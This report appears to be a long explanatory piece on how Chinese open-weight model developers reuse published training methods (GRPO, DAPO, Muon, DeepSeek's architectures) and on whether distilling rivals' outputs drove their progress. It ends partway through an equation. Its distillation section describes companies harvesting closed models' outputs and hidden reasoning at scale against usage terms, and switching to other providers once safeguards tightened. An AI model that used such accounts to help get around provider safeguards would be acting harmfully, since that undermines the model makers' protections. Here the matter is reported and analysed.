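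| Training data | Train a different model on the same text or tasks | How to collect the next and better set |
| Intermediate checkpoints | See what the model had learned at each stage, or branch off from one | Why the maker changed course between stages |
| Records of failed experiments | Skip some dead ends | Whether the idea would also fail under other conditions |

A company can run a model with little more than its weights, but it can't learn much from them about how to train one. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so the software adjusted the parameters at least about 350,000 times. The published file contains only the final values. Nobody can work backwards from these to find the mix of data, the learning rate or the changes the engineers made when something went wrong.

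Open weights let a team practise the later stages of training without paying for pretraining. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training all the parameters of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. A base model, which has had only pretraining, is the best starting point for such practice because the team does not have to undo someone else's post-training. Moonshot released both the base and post-trained versions of Kimi K2 in July 2025. The paper on the next version, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), announces only post-trained checkpoints.

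Developers seldom publish failed experiments, and the lessons can be narrow when they do. *GLM-5* (2026) describes Zhipu's tests of substitutes that need less computation than full attention, the mechanism that compares each token with every earlier one. Zhipu took a model with 9 billion parameters, replaced full attention in half of its layers and trained it further. When the replaced layers alternated with the others and compared each token only with nearby ones, the score on a test with long documents fell from 75 to 45. With another substitute, Gated DeltaNet, the model scored 64. This result may not apply to models trained with Gated DeltaNet from the start, because Zhipu was converting a model that had already learned with full attention, which may be harder. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next, and Moonshot built Kimi K3 on a close relative.

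### The published recipe for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the design of V3 in December 2024 and the training recipe for R1 a month later. It first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that simple rules scored the answers, for example by checking the result of a sum or running code. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

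*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the four stages that the company then used for R1 itself:

1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks.
3. Have the model write many answers, keep the best, add material on other subjects, and fine-tune again on the resulting 800,000 or so samples.
4. Apply reinforcement learning once more, this time also for helpfulness and harmlessness.

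The reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before that, PPO, trains a second model to predict an answer's score and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the second model is hard to train because the score usually arrives only at the end of an answer. The second model also takes up memory. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO needs three sets of weights in memory (the model in training, a fixed copy for reference and the predictor), whereas GRPO needs only the first two.

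GRPO does without predictions by comparing answers to the same question with one another. The model writes a group of answers, a program gives them scores r₁, r₂ and so on, and each answer i gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 of them are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. Then:

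A(right) = (1 + 0.5) / 0.866 = 1.73

A(wrong) = (−1 + 0.5) / 0.866 = −0.58

The training software makes tokens in right answers more likely and tokens in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to each answer's advantage. If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability, usually to 20 per cent in either direction.

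### What happened when ByteDance tried it

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published the best-documented attempt to use this recipe, *DAPO* (2025), on 17 March 2025, about two months after R1. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had already applied its own reinforcement learning to the same model and reported a score of 47 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. ByteDance's plain version of GRPO scored 30. The team then made five changes, one after another:

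| Change | Problem it addressed | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning lost marks for being too long | 36 |
| Let probabilities rise further in each round | The model's answers became nearly identical | 38 |
| Penalise excess length gradually | A sudden penalty gave a misleading signal | 41 |
| Give every token the same weight | Tokens in long answers counted for too little | 42 |
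| Leave out questions the model always or never got right | These questions taught the model nothing | 50 |

In the second change, ByteDance raised the limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one round from 20 to 28 per cent. This small change can matter because the old limit mainly held back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1 per cent could rise only to 1.2 per cent in one round, while a token at 90 per cent had no effective limit. Training therefore strengthened what the model already did and left little room for unusual steps that might work. If the rare token's probability rose by the maximum every time, ten rounds would take it to about 6 per cent under the old limit and 12 per cent under the new one.

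The last change follows from the advantage formula, under which a group of equally good answers has no effect on training. It added eight points, the largest gain of the five, but the team tested the changes only in this order, so the gain might have been smaller without the other four.

The team also had a language model rewrite questions whose answers a grading program could misread. If the answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the model changed the question to ask for the sum of the three numbers in it, 19. The team published about 17,000 questions with whole-number answers, along with the algorithm and the training code.

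ByteDance's team suggested that the R1 report had left out critical details, and cited seven other works as signs that others were struggling to reproduce DeepSeek's results. The missing details may not be the five that ByteDance supplied. DeepSeek might have solved the same problems differently, or avoided them by training on different questions, in which case part of the 17-point gap came from the data. Either way, a strong team with enough chips could not match DeepSeek's result using the published formula alone, but it took only about two months to beat that result, with half as many training steps.

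All five changes fit in a few lines of code, so the knowledge ByteDance lacked could be written down once someone had found it. Finding it required engineers to notice, for example, that the answers in a group had become too alike. The team listed the measurements it watches, including the length and variety of the answers, and warned that a rising score on the training questions is a poor guide to performance on new ones. It also admitted that changes it had analysed carefully often had unexpected results. A written list helps engineers spot such problems but does not replace experience of watching many runs.

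Other developers seem to have picked up the new settings. Eleven months later, Zhipu trained GLM-5 with a form of GRPO that has the same two limits, 20 per cent down and 28 per cent up. It kept GRPO's original way of averaging over each answer, which ByteDance had replaced. It also added IcePop, a published method that discards tokens when the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them assign them probabilities that differ too much. Microsoft ran into the same mismatch when it adapted GRPO, so ByteDance had not found every problem that a larger run would reveal.

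### How later models reused DeepSeek's designs

Moonshot wrote in *Kimi K2* (2025) that the model's design was similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, and the dimensions of the two models bear this out:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Expert sub-networks | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 8 |
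| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

The differences from V3 show more about Moonshot's skill than the similarities do. Moonshot trained small models with different numbers of experts and fitted a scaling law to the results. V3 has 32 times as many experts as it uses for each token. Moonshot found that raising this ratio to 48 cut the compute needed to reach the same error by 13 per cent, so it added experts.

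Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens, from V3's 128 to 64. In its tests, doubling the heads reduced the error by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. But Moonshot wanted a model for long tasks, and with 128 heads the finished model would have needed 83 per cent more computation to handle a text of 128,000 tokens. The company could have copied V3's dimensions from a file, but it had to run its own experiments to know which ones to change. K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula C = 6ND, slightly less than V3's.

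Zhipu took three features of GLM-5 from DeepSeek, each of which needed some adjustment. Multi-head latent attention compresses the model's memory of earlier tokens. Multi-token prediction lets the model predict several tokens ahead, which speeds up its writing. Sparse attention uses a small component called an indexer to select the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the model attends only to those.

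DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads in V3 to suit Nvidia's H800. Zhipu judged the number unsuitable for other chips and cut it by a third, making each head larger to compensate. It also found that DeepSeek's compressed attention worked less well with Muon, the method Zhipu used to adjust the parameters. In a trial, a model with compressed attention scored 33.5 on a coding test, compared with 38.5 for a more conventional design. Zhipu changed Muon to treat each attention head separately, and the score rose to 36.7.

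Zhipu added sparse attention to its finished base model with 20 billion tokens of extra training, whereas DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion for the same purpose. But the model's performance collapsed after a few steps of reinforcement learning when Zhipu used fast routines to pick the 2,048 tokens to attend to. These routines did not always pick the same tokens for the same input. Zhipu solved the problem by switching to a slower standard routine that gives consistent results. Another team might have spent weeks looking for the cause, but can now copy the fix by changing one line of code.

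Ideas also travelled back to DeepSeek. Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024. In February 2025 Moonshot reported how to make it work in larger models, mainly by shrinking the weights a little at each step and controlling the size of the adjustments, according to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*. When Moonshot scaled Muon up further for K2, some values in the attention mechanism grew past 1,000 in a trial run, a level that usually makes training unstable. The kind of remedy Marin used does not work with DeepSeek's compressed attention, because the model never computes some of the values that remedy needs in full when it runs.

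Moonshot devised a different correction. After each step, the training software finds any attention head whose values exceed 100 and scales down the weights responsible. Moonshot trained K2 this way on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single jump in error. Zhipu later reported that treating the heads separately kept the values stable without this correction. In 2026 DeepSeek used Muon to train most of V4's parameters, citing both Jordan's work and Moonshot's. DeepSeek thus benefited from an improvement by Moonshot, which had borrowed DeepSeek's architecture.

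Kimi Delta Attention, another of Moonshot's designs, has spread in the same way. It keeps a summary of the earlier text that stays the same size however long the text becomes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a base model, compares the design with Gated DeltaNet in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Moonshot's design scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics and 5 points higher on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the base model's developers adopted it.

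### What DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 disclose and withhold

DeepSeek described V4's architecture in enough detail for another team to build the same network. It also published the learning rates, batch sizes and the order in which it lengthened the training texts. It was more open about difficulties than it had been with V3, whose training had gone smoothly. V4's error jumped repeatedly, and returning to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent further jumps. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert sub-networks, and the router seemed to make those values worse.

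DeepSeek found two fixes. The first has the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which breaks the cycle in which the router and the experts disturb each other. This slows training by about 20 per cent while it is on, so the software uses it only for a while after a jump. The second caps certain values in the expert sub-networks at 10, a technique for which DeepSeek cites a 2025 publication by OpenAI. DeepSeek wrote that it did not fully understand why the fixes worked and was sharing them so that others could investigate. Another team can also use the fixes without knowing why they work, as long as they still work in the models it builds.

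DeepSeek disclosed much less about data. It listed mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other categories, and said it had removed batches of automatically generated pages. It did not release the proportions, the filtering programs or the text itself. For post-training, it used GRPO to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match more than ten of them. It disclosed the algorithm and the types of reward used for the specialists, but not the tasks.

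When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it had not disclosed the training data and methods, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted. Eleven days later it published the weights and a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, a reader's guide to the 47-page report, counts six software repositories that Moonshot released under permissive licences, while the weights have a more restrictive one. The repositories include fast code for the attention mechanism and a library for spreading experts across chips.

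The guide also explains a detail that a reader of the model's code might overlook. Kimi Delta Attention lets parts of its summary fade with each new token. To process 16 tokens together, the software has to divide by the accumulated fading, and when the fading is strong the result can be too large for the chip's number format. Moonshot set a floor of −5 on the logarithm of the fading per token, so over 16 tokens the result stays below:

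e^(5 × 16) = e^80 ≈ 5.5 × 10³⁴

The format can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the chip can do the whole calculation with its fastest circuits. The code needed to run the model would show the −5, but the reason for it is in the report.

Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot described how it collected its training data sets but did not release them, so nobody could reproduce the model from scratch. One of the repositories contains the platform Moonshot used to train K3 on agent tasks with reinforcement learning. The platform runs each task on an isolated computer, but a team that installs it still has to supply tasks and ways of scoring them.

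The missing data also makes the published methods harder to judge. Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, and credits both new architecture and "refined training and data recipes". If most of the gain came from data, a team that copied only the architecture would miss most of it.

Some reports give more detail about data than V4's does. While developing K2, Moonshot tested whether a model learns more from rewritten text than from repeated text. An early version of K2 answered 23.8 per cent of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the same encyclopedia articles, and 28.9 per cent after one pass over ten different rewordings of them. Zhipu wrote that GLM-5's training text included about 10 million pairs of software problems and proposed fixes, and that it had built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software projects. For reinforcement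 learning in mathematics and science, it kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Another team could repeat these methods but would have to collect and check the data itself.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrote *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) to share the experience that published reports leave out. The playbook opens with the complaint that these reports show only what worked, and not the late-night debugging, the jumps in error or a subtle bug in how the software divided work among chips. Other chapters cover whether a team should train a model at all, how to choose a starting design and how to test each change before relying on it. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, the summary of a lecture based on the playbook, Lewis Tunstall says that most of the decisions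 that matter never appear in the final paper.

Hugging Face also publishes data, and its *Smol, multilingual, long-context reasoner* lists a set of mathematical texts with 50 billion tokens. An earlier manual on training with many chips drew on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. Those experiments used at most 512 chips, and the SmolLM3 model has 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth of K3's total. The manuals' advice on how to run a fair test should carry over to larger models, but they are less likely to cover failures that appear only at V4's size, such as the jumps that DeepSeek could not fully explain.

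### The diffusion cascade

Ben Cottier, who wrote the case studies of GPT-3's imitators, describes a "diffusion cascade" that begins when one company has a model nobody else can make. Other developers then publish tools, data, methods and smaller models, each of which supplies part of what is needed to reproduce it. Later developers have less to work out for themselves, so the whole model spreads sooner than it would if every team worked alone.

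OpenAI did not publish the software it used to split GPT-3 across chips, and several teams, including those behind OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX, used Nvidia's Megatron-LM instead. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 thought that a high-school student could do the same with Nvidia's code and enough money. Sid Black of EleutherAI found the code frustrating and slow to work with, but he was glad to have it because it ran fast. Cottier could not measure how much time the code saved, and it did little to reduce the need for chips.

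A cascade can be fast because teams can work out different methods at the same time and share them. If a model depends on four unpublished methods and each takes a team about three months to work out, one team working on them in turn needs about a year. Four teams that each work out a different method and publish it need about three months, plus the time to read and test one another's work. The saving disappears if all the teams work on the same method, or if nobody publishes one of the four.

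The models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu fit this description well. GLM-5 combines DeepSeek's attention designs and GRPO with Muon, and DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon with Moonshot's improvements. In July 2026, three months after V4, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3 and merged them using the same general method DeepSeek had used for V4's specialists. Moonshot might have got the idea from DeepSeek, but the method was public before V4, so both companies could have taken it from the same earlier papers.

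These reports are good evidence that open-weight developers learn a great deal from one another about architecture and training algorithms, but weaker evidence that they get most of their knowledge this way. Developers cite only work they are willing to name, and methods they learned from a new employee or through gossip would not appear in the references. Some of the published ideas also came from closed companies, as with the values that DeepSeek capped.

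Data is the larger gap in the evidence, because hardly any developers publish their data or practice tasks. A team that learned mainly from other developers' releases should therefore struggle with both, even if it read every release. Yet several companies have reached similar performance, so they must have built good data separately, bought it from the same suppliers or obtained some of it from stronger models.

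Closed labs can copy published methods too, as Ho noted. A method like Muon or Kimi Delta Attention therefore narrows the gap between open and closed models mainly when the closed labs already had an equally good method.

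## How much open-weight developers gain from training on rival models' outputs

Open-weight developers rarely publish their practice tasks and worked answers. One way to get both is distillation, in which a stronger model (the teacher) writes them for another model (the student) to learn from. Much distillation is uncontroversial, since the leading companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission, and how much of their progress comes from it.

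### Copying words and copying probabilities

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that halfway through a proof a teacher gives "so" 70 per cent, "then" 20 per cent and "but" 10 per cent. In distillation as researchers originally defined it, the student learns to match all of these numbers. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's, the training software tries to reduce

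L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

This sum is smallest when q equals p for every token. To calculate the sum, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which it can get from its own models and from open-weight ones.

A customer of a closed model normally sees only the finished text. If the teacher happened to write "so", the student trains on

L = −log q("so")

and gets no sign that "but" was also possible. Over many answers the two methods pull the student in the same direction, because the teacher will write "but" one time in ten. But learning from samples takes longer. The error in estimating a 10 per cent probability from n samples is about √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), so it takes around 900 samples to get within one percentage point. As Epoch AI notes, people now use "distillation" loosely to cover training on sampled text, and the accusations against Chinese developers mostly concern distillation in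 this sense.

The lost precision often matters little, because a student needs a route to the right answer more than it needs the exact odds of each wording. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes a success is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent

The model learns nothing from more than 98 per cent of such groups, but it can learn immediately from a single correct solution produced by a stronger model.

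The teacher's developer had to find tasks of the right difficulty, write scoring rules and keep a long training run stable, but none of that work is visible in the teacher's answers. The student's developer can therefore train a model to solve the same problems without learning how to create that ability from scratch.

### What smaller models learned from R1

DeepSeek ran the best-known public experiment when it released R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the roughly 800,000 samples it had assembled while training R1. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

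| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA questions have four choices each, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The largest student kept about 80 per cent of R1's margin over guessing, while the smallest kept 19 per cent. On MATH, though, even the smallest student did well. The largest student is smaller relative to R1 than the table suggests, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total.

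Using reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek got the same 32-billion-parameter base model to 47 per cent on AIME and ByteDance got it to 50, well below the distilled model's 72.6.

Distillation was cheap, too. Epoch AI puts the 800,000 samples at about 4 billion tokens, so by the formula C = 6ND one pass over them takes:

C = 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is less than 1/4,000 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. It excludes the compute Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen and all the compute DeepSeek used to make R1, though a developer that distils someone else's model doesn't have to supply the compute that made the teacher. No student model scored higher than its teacher on any of the three tests.

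### Why researchers once thought imitation was a dead end

Two years earlier, the evidence had pointed the other way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers at first rated the fine-tuned models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more by building better base models.

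The models trained on R1's outputs had better base models and about 27 times as much text to learn from. The text included long chains of reasoning, so they could learn a procedure as well as a style. Their mathematics scores are much too high to be explained by style. Part of the 2023 finding still holds, since the base model limits what distillation can add. For example, OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse than its large ones on questions that require recalling many facts.

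To measure how much the reasoning adds, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The first student scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, and the second scored 71.8 per cent. The student trained on the full reasoning therefore failed about three in ten fewer problems than the other. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective, but a student can still learn from the summaries. The experiment does not measure the total gain from distillation, because both scores include what the students could already do before training on Claude's output.

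### How much computing power distillation saves

Anson Ho guesses from a few imperfect comparisons that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute by a factor of several. In his essay for Epoch AI, distilling from R1 appears to reduce the pretraining compute a model needs by a factor of several if judged by GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more if judged by MATH. Ho distrusts results that vary so much by test, so he looks for models that kept their teacher models' abilities across many subjects.

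One of Ho's examples is Olmo 3, which used a sixth as many training tokens as a Qwen model of the same size, and therefore a sixth as much pretraining compute. Ho treats this reduction as an upper limit on the gain from distillation, because distillation was only one part of Ai2's method. His other example is OpenAI's mini models, whose speed suggests they have several times fewer parameters than their teacher models. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. But outsiders don't know how many tokens OpenAI used for either model, so they can't calculate how much less compute the smaller model needed.

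DeepSeek and OpenAI were also distilling their own models, which they had full access to. A rival that sees only the text of the answers would probably save less. But it can choose among several companies' models and learn from whichever is best at each kind of task.

Ho is also cautious because distillation gets harder as the student model gets smaller. He would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. This concern hardly applies to a model as large as Kimi K3.

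He also suspects that distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. That would fit open-weight models' longer lag on private tests, but a developer that wrote its own practice questions for the public tests would produce the same pattern without distillation.

### Why long tasks still need reinforcement learning

Ho's remaining doubt comes from Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings. So a developer that wants such a model must build the practice environments and run the training itself.

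Imitation works less well on long tasks because the teacher's examples cover only the situations the teacher got into. Suppose a student model is repairing a large program, and at each step it has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake its teacher would not have made. The chance that it has made no such mistake after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and after 500 steps it is below 1 per cent. Once it makes one, it has to recover from a kind of error that its training examples rarely show how to fix. In reinforcement learning, the model makes these errors during training and is rewarded when it recovers.

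The contest results of models trained on R1's outputs do not contradict Lambert, because a contest problem is short and has one answer that a program can check, whereas an agent may work on a piece of software for hours. Chinese developers also act as if he were right. DeepSeek and Moonshot both trained specialist models with reinforcement learning before merging them into V4 and K3. Microsoft has shown that a team can teach a model to reason without imitating another model.

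Distillation and reinforcement learning also work well together. A few good examples from a teacher can raise a model's success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, which makes its own attempts useful for training. The developer still needs the skill to run reinforcement learning, but it can skip some of the most expensive early exploration.

### What American companies and agencies allege

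Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, breaks down the more than 16 million exchanges that the company accused three Chinese developers of generating in breach of its terms:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
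| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions because technical records matched the companies' infrastructure and, in two cases, specific employees. It also said the traffic looked different from ordinary use.

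DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Lambert has suggested, its share comes to about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to train the R1 students. Moonshot's share would be 34 billion tokens and MiniMax's 130 billion. Lambert thought about 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. MiniMax apparently valued the data, since it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release during the campaign.

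Some of the traffic is evidence that the developers already know how to do reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which is the job of the scoring program in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that some developers use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. Grades and tasks are of little use to a team without that skill, but they would help a skilled team that can't buy good data, which is how Lambert described the Chinese labs he visited.

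Anthropic reported larger numbers in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. It also linked more than 23 million to Moonshot, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

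Before those figures came out, Lambert had told Shao that Anthropic's evidence was too small to show mass theft. That objection is weaker now, because Alibaba's alleged total alone is nine times the February figure for all three companies. Lambert also said he did not know how often Chinese companies extracted reasoning that a closed model is meant to hide and how often they paid for answers like any other customer. That objection still stands, because hidden reasoning is more useful for training and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much of it a developer obtained.

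NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) goes further, calling distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The US agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. But scale alone does not establish how important distillation was, because a company can collect a great deal of data that makes only a modest difference to its models.

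Some of the dates are also hard to accept. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 after their first release, so some of the other entries may refer to later versions. But R1 as released in January 2025 can't have been trained on outputs from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

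The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That is possible, but Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used the data only late in post-training. Fable 5's answers may have improved K3's coding, but they can't explain how Moonshot pretrained a model of that size.

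There is little independent evidence about training on rival models' outputs. Analysts have compared the words that different models overuse, and the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. He has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on text from DeepSeek's.

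China's Commerce Ministry has given the clearest reply, saying that American officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about distillation in November.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters took a different approach and reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the investigation, describes several openly published projects:

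- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models.
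- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to coordinate such teams.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers because they pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and can then reuse it in training as often as they like. The university researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

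These documents establish that distillation from American models is common in China and that many people do it openly. They are weaker evidence about the best open-weight models, because the projects are mostly small and GPT-4o was almost two years old by the time of the Meituan paper. A company that trained its flagship model on a rival's outputs would also have good reason not to publish a paper about it. The review also found that the Chinese government promotes distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, which is a different goal from matching the frontier, and that it does not tell companies to distil American models.

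People close to the matter disagree about how important distillation is. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, and neither gave a figure for how much worse the models would be without distillation.

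### The test that began in late 2026

American companies have started to make distillation harder, so outsiders may soon see how much Chinese developers depend on it. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. That figure covers Claude's reasoning in particular, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so developers may have lost less access to ordinary answers. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described that company's own defences.

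The first reported effects of safeguards against distillation came on 26 November. Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one of two people who described the delay to Reuters said better safeguards were partly to blame. Constantin reports that a person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. The sources are anonymous, but if they are close to the companies, they have little reason to invent an embarrassing dependence on rivals' models.

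Yet on 23 November Zhipu had released another model, GLM-5.4. Zhipu built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models with 2 to 3 trillion. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) also reports that the model can interpret images and that Zhipu offered it through its coding subscription.

GLM-5.4 shows that Zhipu can still improve its products, but not that it can do so without distillation. Zhipu may have trained the model on answers it collected before the safeguards tightened. The American agencies say that by mid-2026 it had gathered billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The delay to GLM-5.5 is also ambiguous evidence, because a model four times the size of the previous one could be late for many reasons.

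The next year should be more informative. If distillation provides most of the progress, Chinese models should stall once the old data runs out. GLM-5.5 would then be roughly as good as the American models whose answers Zhipu had collected by the autumn of 2026, even if it came out well into 2027. Chinese models would fall further behind the frontier with each new closed model, especially in long reasoning and agentic coding, the abilities developers tried hardest to extract.

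If distillation is one useful input among several, as Reuters's two sources said, the safeguards should delay Zhipu but not cause a lasting decline. Zhipu would need a few more months to write its own tasks and do more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.5 would then arrive in early 2027 and trail the newest closed models by roughly the usual four to eight months, and the model after it would be no further behind.

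A steady lag could also mean that developers had found other models to learn from. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models suggests how easily that could happen. Open-weight models are an even easier source, since a developer can run one on its own chips and see all its output probabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on one broad index in November, so other Chinese developers can now learn from a model of about that level without querying Anthropic's models. Safeguards on closed models therefore mainly protect abilities that no open-weight model yet has.

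New American limits on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, complicate the test because they could also slow Chinese developers. A chip shortage would mostly mean fewer or smaller models, while losing good teacher models should weaken reasoning and agent skills in models of the same size. The difference won't be perfectly clear, because a developer that loses its teacher models needs more chips to replace them with reinforcement learning.

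## How much of the performance gap computing power explains

A late or disappointing model can result from a shortage of chips, the loss of a teacher model, a lack of skill or all three. Researchers can try to separate these causes by comparing many models at once. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and corrected the scores for guessing. They then fitted this equation:

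ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

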